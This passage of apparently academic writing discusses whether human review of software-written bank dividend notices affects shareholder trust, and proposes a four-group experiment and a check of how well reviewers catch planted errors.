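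A practitioner needs to know whether to have the notice checked, while a researcher wants to know whether the check affects shareholders' trust and whether it should. Cheng's surveys begin to answer the first of the researcher's questions. They treat oversight as something that can raise trust rather than as a part of trust.

Leaving oversight out of the definition of trust seems right. If researchers added "a human can stop the software" to integrity, dependability and competence, a bank could raise its trust score by hiring a reviewer, even if shareholders were no more willing to rely on the bank. A better solution may be to measure oversight separately, alongside trust, as Hon and Grunig did with control mutuality.

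An experiment could test whether the older model needs this addition. Researchers would divide shareholders into four groups and give them all the same notice. Two groups would read that an employee wrote it and two that software did, and one group in each pair would also read that an accountant had checked it. Everyone would then answer Hon and Grunig's questions and say whether they would act on the notice. If the check made people more willing to act only by raising their ratings for integrity, dependability and competence, the existing model would be enough. If it made people more willing to act even when their ratings were the same, the model would be incomplete. Comparing the pairs would also show whether a human check matters more when software wrote the notice, as Batch's interviews suggest.

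Researchers could also ask shareholders how likely it is that someone at the bank would catch a wrong dividend before it reached them, and compare the answers with the share of planted errors that the bank's reviewer finds. This would show whether shareholders' trust in the checking matches how well it works.
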